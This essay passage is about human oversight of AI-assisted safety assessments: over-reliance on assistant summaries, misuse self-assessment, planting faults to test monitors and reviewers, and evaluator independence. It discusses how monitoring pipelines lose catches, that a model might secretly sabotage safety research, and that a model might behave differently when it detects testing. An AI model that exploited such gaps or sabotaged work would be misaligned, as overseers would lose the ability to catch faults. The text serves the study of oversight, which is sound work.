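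To catch this, the engineer needed to know roughly what such an incident should produce and to keep asking when something didn't fit, but didn't need to write any code. In a similar case in the April card, the model reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. The user doubted it, and Anthropic noted that the error rate was also too high for a finished run, which someone who had watched many runs would recognise.

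Another case in the same card took hardly any expertise to resolve. A user asked whether an Anthropic interface would accept two user messages in a row. The model agreed that it would, then said it wouldn't, and gave a confident explanation each time. The user asked it to run a test, and a single request showed that the interface accepted them. Thinking of a simple check, and insisting on it even when an answer sounds conclusive, is as much a habit as a skill, and people can lose that habit just as they can lose a skill.

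Published examples like these mostly show errors that somebody caught, so they can't show how many were missed. But they suggest that an assessor's own experience reading transcripts is worth protecting. In the invented honesty evaluation, an assessor who had read many transcripts might remember that models often mention placeholder data near the end of a long message, and so ask how the grader had treated those answers. An assessor who had read only the grader's summaries would have no reason to check this.

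Assessors also need to know enough about the test equipment to tell a harmless crash from one that the model might have caused. They need a sense of how large a difference chance alone can produce, or they will accept an assistant's explanation of why three failures are better than five. Not everyone on a team has to be good at all of this, but someone does, and that person has to keep practising on real cases.

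Newcomers are a harder problem than experienced staff. A senior assessor who learned to read transcripts before assistants could summarise them may lose some sharpness but recover it with practice. Someone hired this year may never have read a few hundred transcripts from beginning to end, because an assistant could always summarise them faster. Reading them is dull, and a manager under pressure would be quick to hand the work to a model. But it is how assessors learn what normal behaviour looks like, and they need to know that to notice when an assistant wrongly calls something normal.

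## What reliance gains, and what could limit its effects

Assessors can't go back to reading everything themselves. In February 2026, Anthropic's monitor was flagging about 10,000 items a week from employees' use of Claude Code, and a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Reading 10,000 transcripts at four minutes each would take about 667 hours, or a week of full-time work for 17 people, and the monitor had already selected those items. If the researcher had instead read 20 sessions at random, they would have had a 2 per cent chance of finding a problem that occurs in one session in 1,000.

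Experiments in other fields also suggest that AI help is usually worth having. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Few of those tasks resembled safety assessment.

A more recent paper from Anthropic, *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), describes a method for catching people who misuse Claude, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it replies. A short added instruction tells Claude to judge whether the request might be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. On Claude Fable 5, this flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger AI classifier considered potentially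 harmful, including 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, and 1 per cent of those it considered harmless.

Self-assessment was therefore scored against another AI system, a classifier. Misuse that both systems miss doesn't lower the score, and misuse that only self-assessment catches counts as a false alarm. According to 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic also trained the method on assessments written by a stronger Claude model, so some of the agreement may come from imitation. O’Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, objects that a prompt that gets the model to help could also get it to approve its own answer.

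The misuse the method has found is better evidence, because people can check it without relying on the classifier's score. Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed. But even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about 10,000 false alarms per million conversations, so people still depend on the model to prioritise flags for review.

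### When the help is only just good enough

Arguably, AI help will make system cards worse before it makes them better. Staff don't rely on models while their drafts are obviously bad, and relying on them does little harm once the drafts are very good. The harm comes in between, when drafts are barely passable but save enough time that staff accept them.

Suppose staff write system cards that deserve 85 out of 100, and start accepting an assistant's drafts once those deserve 70. Quality drops to 70 when they switch and recovers fully only when the assistant reaches 85. The recovery time depends on how fast models improve, and the size of the drop depends on how well staff can judge a draft. Quality would not drop if staff waited to switch until the drafts deserved 85.

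Other pressures could make the decline worse. If AI speeds up development, assessors and outside critics will have less time with each model. Developers may also keep more of the evidence secret to protect their methods, and have stronger reasons to play down risk as governments become more willing to intervene. But assistants can rerun experiments, vary one condition at a time and read far more transcripts than staff could. Developers may also put more effort into system cards as more depends on them.

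The argument is plausible, but writing a system card involves several different tasks. An assistant may already be better than staff at finding a mistake in a table but barely adequate at deciding which of fifty results belongs in the summary. Staff who have seen it do the first job well may give it the second too early.

### Writing down a judgment first

An assessor who records a judgment before seeing the assistant's output has to think about the evidence without help. The record also lets others see how much the assessor's judgment later changed. In the hypothetical honesty evaluation, the engineer could spend about two hours reading 30 answers, noting the kinds of failure they contain and estimating the overall failure rate before asking the assistant for its analysis. If the engineer estimated 7 per cent and the system card reports 3, a reviewer can ask what changed.

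In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to reduce overreliance on AI advice. Their 199 participants, recruited online, chose substitutes for high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, while others had to wait for it or click to request it. People followed bad advice less often with these designs than when they were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But they gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, and the benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

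In a later experiment with professionals, reported in *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record their own findings first were no slower, but they agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording a judgment may therefore make people stick to it, even when it is poor.

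Recording a judgment before seeing the AI's answer does not reliably stop people from following bad advice. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' experiment each stated a probability before they saw the AI's answer, and still became more confident in its wrong answers. The record is therefore useful more for what reviewers can learn from it than for any protection it gives the assessor.

Recording a first impression before reading the assistant's summary can also easily become a formality. An engineer who has to fill in a box before opening the summary may write "around 5 per cent" after reading two answers. Nobody can form a first impression of 5,000 transcripts, but assessors can form one of a small sample. They can also spend twenty minutes listing from memory what to test, which would show whether the assistant's list had left anything out.

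### Redoing a random sample without help

As a second check, a person can repeat randomly chosen cases from the assistant's work without looking at its answers. This catches errors that are common enough to turn up in a modest sample.

In the honesty evaluation, the grader model passed 2,774 answers, of which 120 mentioned placeholder data only near the end. A random sample of 100 passed answers would contain about four of these, with a 99 per cent chance of at least one. The engineer could read the sample in less than seven hours and would very probably learn that the grader had made a judgment that decided the result. The sample should also include some of the 140 runs that the assistant discarded as technical failures, because graded answers can't show whether the assistant was right to discard those runs.

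Anthropic's review of its contractor conversations shows how easily a check of an AI system's work can overlook what the system missed. The Next Web reported that 757 of the 1,197 transcripts Claude Sonnet 5 flagged came from Anthropic's own teams, and that all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This was a sensible way to check whether the flagged conversations were harmful, but staff would have had to sample unflagged conversations to find out what Sonnet 5 had missed.

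Even then, if a random sample of 300 exchanges had contained no missed misuse, it would have shown with about 95 per cent confidence only that the rate of missed misuse was below 1 per cent. In a gap of 133 million exchanges, there could still have been nearly 1.33 million cases. For rare and serious behaviour, a random sample can show little more than that the assistant isn't generally careless.

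Whoever reads the sample also has to do so without the assistant's influence. A person who has spent the week reading the assistant's group names will read the sample with them in mind, so someone from another team would be a better choice. The reader must also be able to interpret raw transcripts, a skill people may lose if they rarely practise it.

### Planting known faults

Neither check shows how many faults the assessors and their assistant missed, because nobody knows how many there were. If someone plants faults in the material beforehand, the team can count how many it finds.

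Airports have long tested screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. This can also keep screeners alert. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues found that volunteers searched better for rare targets after short bursts of practice in which targets were common and they were told whether they had found them.

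Anthropic has used planted faults to test its automated audit and its monitor, but it scored only the models, not the people using them. In the sabotage report, it also acknowledged that it had not tested its monitoring from end to end. People could notice far fewer attacks than the monitor catches. If the monitor catches 91 per cent of planted attacks, the filter keeps 90 per cent of those, the summary includes 90 per cent of what is left and the researcher notices 80 per cent of the attacks in the summary, only 59 per cent of the planted attacks get noticed. Apart from the first, these figures are invented.

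An end-to-end test of assessors would compare two groups, or arms. One would search for the planted faults alone and the other with the assistant. Siddique's illustrative figures give a target: 85 per cent found by a person working alone with enough time, and 68 per cent by a person reviewing an AI's draft on a shorter schedule. The number of planted faults each arm needs is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

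Here p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent if there is no real difference, and 0.84 sets the test's *power*, its chance of detecting a real difference of this size, at 80 per cent. With detection rates of 0.85 and 0.68, the first bracket squared is about 7.85, the second is 0.3451 and the divisor is 0.0289, so n is about 94.

| Detection rates to tell apart | Planted faults in each arm |
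|---|---|
| 85% and 50% | 25 |
| 85% and 68% | 94 |
| 85% and 70% | 118 |
| 85% and 80% | 903 |

The 70 per cent row gives Siddique's prediction for when both groups have the full schedule. That comparison would be the fairer test of the assistant itself.

The formula assumes that detections are independent. That is unlikely if one assessor looks for ten faults, since a careful person will find more of them. If results from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, each arm needs 1.9 times as many results, or about 178. Planting the same faults in both arms would save work, as long as no one searches in both.

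### What the test would cost before a release

A team with a release date would struggle to run this test. Suppose 94 faults take an hour each to write and check, and the team hides each one among 19 ordinary transcripts. The unaided group has 1,880 transcripts to read, which takes about 125 hours at four minutes each. If the group with the assistant needs a third of that time, the test takes about 260 hours in total, or six and a half weeks of one person's work. A team of four with four weeks left before release would spend about two-fifths of its remaining time on the test.

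A version that took less time would also be less realistic. One fault in every 20 transcripts is already far more than an assessor would normally meet, and people find a larger share of faults when faults are common. At one in 100, the unaided group alone would need more than 600 hours. With only 20 faults in each arm, the test would detect a gap between 85 and 68 per cent only about one time in four, so a result of "no significant difference" would be close to worthless.

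Staff don't have to do all this in the weeks before a release. They could work between releases, using transcripts from an older model, or plant two dozen faults in each of four assessments and combine the results. Combining them assumes that the assistant doesn't change much across the four assessments, which is doubtful when a new one arrives every few months.

A team could instead look for a larger effect than a drop in the average. In the invented example of an assistant related to the assessed model, the assessor and assistant together found about 91 per cent of ordinary faults and 36 per cent of the faults the two models shared. Planting around 15 faults of each kind would usually reveal a gap that wide, and a team could prepare them in a few days. However, it is hard to know which faults the models share, and an assistant may recognise an artificial fault more easily than a real one.

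### A second model and a record of the first one's work

Using another company's model as a second assistant would help catch some of those shared faults. If a related assistant catches 30 per cent of them and an unrelated one 80 per cent, the two together would catch 86 per cent if their misses were independent. The real figure would be lower, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Assessors could also read the transcripts on which the two models disagree, which would be a better selection than either model's summary would give them.

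The main drawback of consulting a competitor's model is the risk to confidentiality, but a developer could avoid showing a competitor anything by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. The open model might be less capable, and staff would have more disagreements to sort out, but a second opinion is probably still worth having for a job like grading. It would help less with choosing what to test, since two models trained on much of the same public writing may suggest similar tests.

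Recording which claims began with an AI assistant takes almost no effort if the software does it automatically. Reviewers could then check the transcripts for any claim that no person had made independently. METR has already done something comparable in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, whose reviewers tried to mark each place where their conclusions drew on material the public couldn't see, such as Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

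No experiment has tested whether such labels improve safety reviews, and related findings are discouraging. Software engineers who knew that code was AI-written looked at it for longer but checked it no more thoroughly. Volunteers who knew that a writing assistant was biased still shifted their views. Labels also can't show what the assistant left out, because an omitted transcript never leads to a claim that could be labelled. To reveal omissions, the record would need to include what staff asked the assistant to do, which cases it skipped and which settings it chose by default.

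It may be most useful after a year, when a developer could compare how often reviewers had to correct claims that began with an assistant and claims that began with a person. This would give the developer some evidence on whether the assistant's help shifts its own assessors' judgments, without running an experiment before a release. The comparison would be imperfect because staff choose which claims to hand to the assistant.

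### Keeping people who understand the work

Anthropic has made review by human experts a condition of its own safety argument. Its sabotage report lists developments that would make the argument stop applying to later models. One is that a model does important work that no human experts routinely review in enough depth to spot serious issues "sufficiently often".

At the time, the company said no critical part of its research was commonly done by Claude without frequent human participation and review. The company found this only weakly reassuring. It thought a model that secretly did poor work on safety research could still make an experiment take up to four times as long, and it expected people to be less involved as it built more automated research agents.

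As a rule, the condition has the advantage of covering every kind of help, including kinds nobody has thought to test. An expert who understands how an evaluation works can question a default threshold or a missing category. But the condition is hard to verify, because a researcher who reads summaries of thousands of flags is taking part, and that alone doesn't show whether the review is deep enough.

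A developer could plant faults to measure whether reviewers catch them "sufficiently often". If it decided that reviewers should catch at least 70 per cent of serious faults in each safety function, it could plant 20 in one function and investigate if reviewers found fewer than 14. Twenty faults are too few to estimate the catch rate precisely, but enough to reveal a function where reviewers catch only a quarter of faults, because they would almost never find 14.

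To keep such people, a developer has to let them spend part of each week on work that an assistant would do faster. Managers may see that time as wasted until something goes wrong. Keeping these people is also the only one of these remedies that takes years to restore once a developer has given it up.

### What outside evaluators can add

Outside evaluators who didn't work on the assessment can run these checks. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access like an employee's, to bring evaluators' understanding of its systems closer to its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, adds that they have company laptops and offices and much the same internal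 tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes but can require it to remove some kinds of confidential information, and METR can tell readers whether it thinks the removals were justified.

Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, has argued for this kind of arrangement in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outsiders have usually tested the final version of a model shortly before release, by which time the model may already have done harm inside the company. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover every place where staff use the model. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

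Reliance on assistants is another reason to give evaluators access early. By the time a system card exists, someone has already accepted the list of things to test, the rule for discarding runs and the threshold for counting a failure. An evaluator who is present when staff make those choices can ask for the alternatives.

Apollo Research is trying this at OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work there for four months, looking at training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), prevent it from publishing what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. This could matter for the study of reliance, because people are more likely to mention in conversation than to write down whether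 they read a patch before accepting it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo can at least disclose the refusal.

Access alone may not change decisions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may not achieve much if evaluators have too few resources or if developers give their findings little weight. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that companies don't yet make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Evaluators can check whether a grader passed 120 doubtful answers, but they can't check in the same way whether the risk is "low" or "very low".

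### Independent of the company but not of its model

Definitions of an independent evaluator usually concern ownership, money and control over publication. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks companies not to own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make their pay depend on the findings. Anthropic also requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally.

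Critics doubt that evaluators meet even these conditions in spirit. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the Forum's more detailed standard can't address evaluators' fear of losing future access if they publish an unwelcome finding. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce discloses in its *Independence and Transparency Policy* that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from donations by Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from OpenAI employees. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it from inside, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better.

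An evaluator could satisfy every financial condition and still use the same AI assistant as the developer. The AI Evaluator Forum letter asks for access to the same tools that senior staff use for comparable assessments, which at Anthropic would presumably include Claude. The request is reasonable because six people can't read 10,000 flagged items a week, and neither can the company's own staff. But the letter sets no condition on which models evaluators use. Evaluators who do most of their reading through Claude depend on Anthropic operationally in the ordinary sense of the word, although the company probably had other kinds of dependence in mind.

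The value of a second opinion depends on Goldman's test, which is whether the second source would reject a false claim that the first one accepts. Suppose a developer reports that its model is free of a certain fault, and there is a 20 per cent chance that it missed one. If there is no fault, evaluators agree with the report 95 per cent of the time. If the developer missed a fault, evaluators with their own methods still agree 40 per cent of the time, and those who use the developer's assistant agree 85 per cent. Agreement from the first group cuts the chance of a missed fault from 20 to about 10 per cent, while agreement from the second cuts it only to about 18 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an honest and well-funded evaluation could add very little.

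Outside evaluators can still be useful when they use the same model as the developer's staff. They choose their own questions and have no product to release, and METR has disagreed with Anthropic about its early-warning threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists "methodological independence" as something outside assessors can offer. A team can have a good deal of this independence while using the same assistant for routine coding, but much less if the assistant also picks the transcripts, grades them and summarises the results.

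Evaluators could reduce the problem by naming the models they used for each task and by having one or two team members work without the developer's model. They could also test the monitors and graders directly. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build their monitors from their own internal models, and it treats the trustworthiness of those monitors as a claim for outsiders to test.

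Planting faults may be the job that suits outsiders best. They can plant a fault without telling the developer's staff, and because they planted it, they know the right answer whichever model they use for the rest of their work. OpenAI has already let METR stress-test its monitors, according to Mowshowitz. A similar exercise could track planted faults past the monitors to the assessors who read the summaries, and count how many reach the report.
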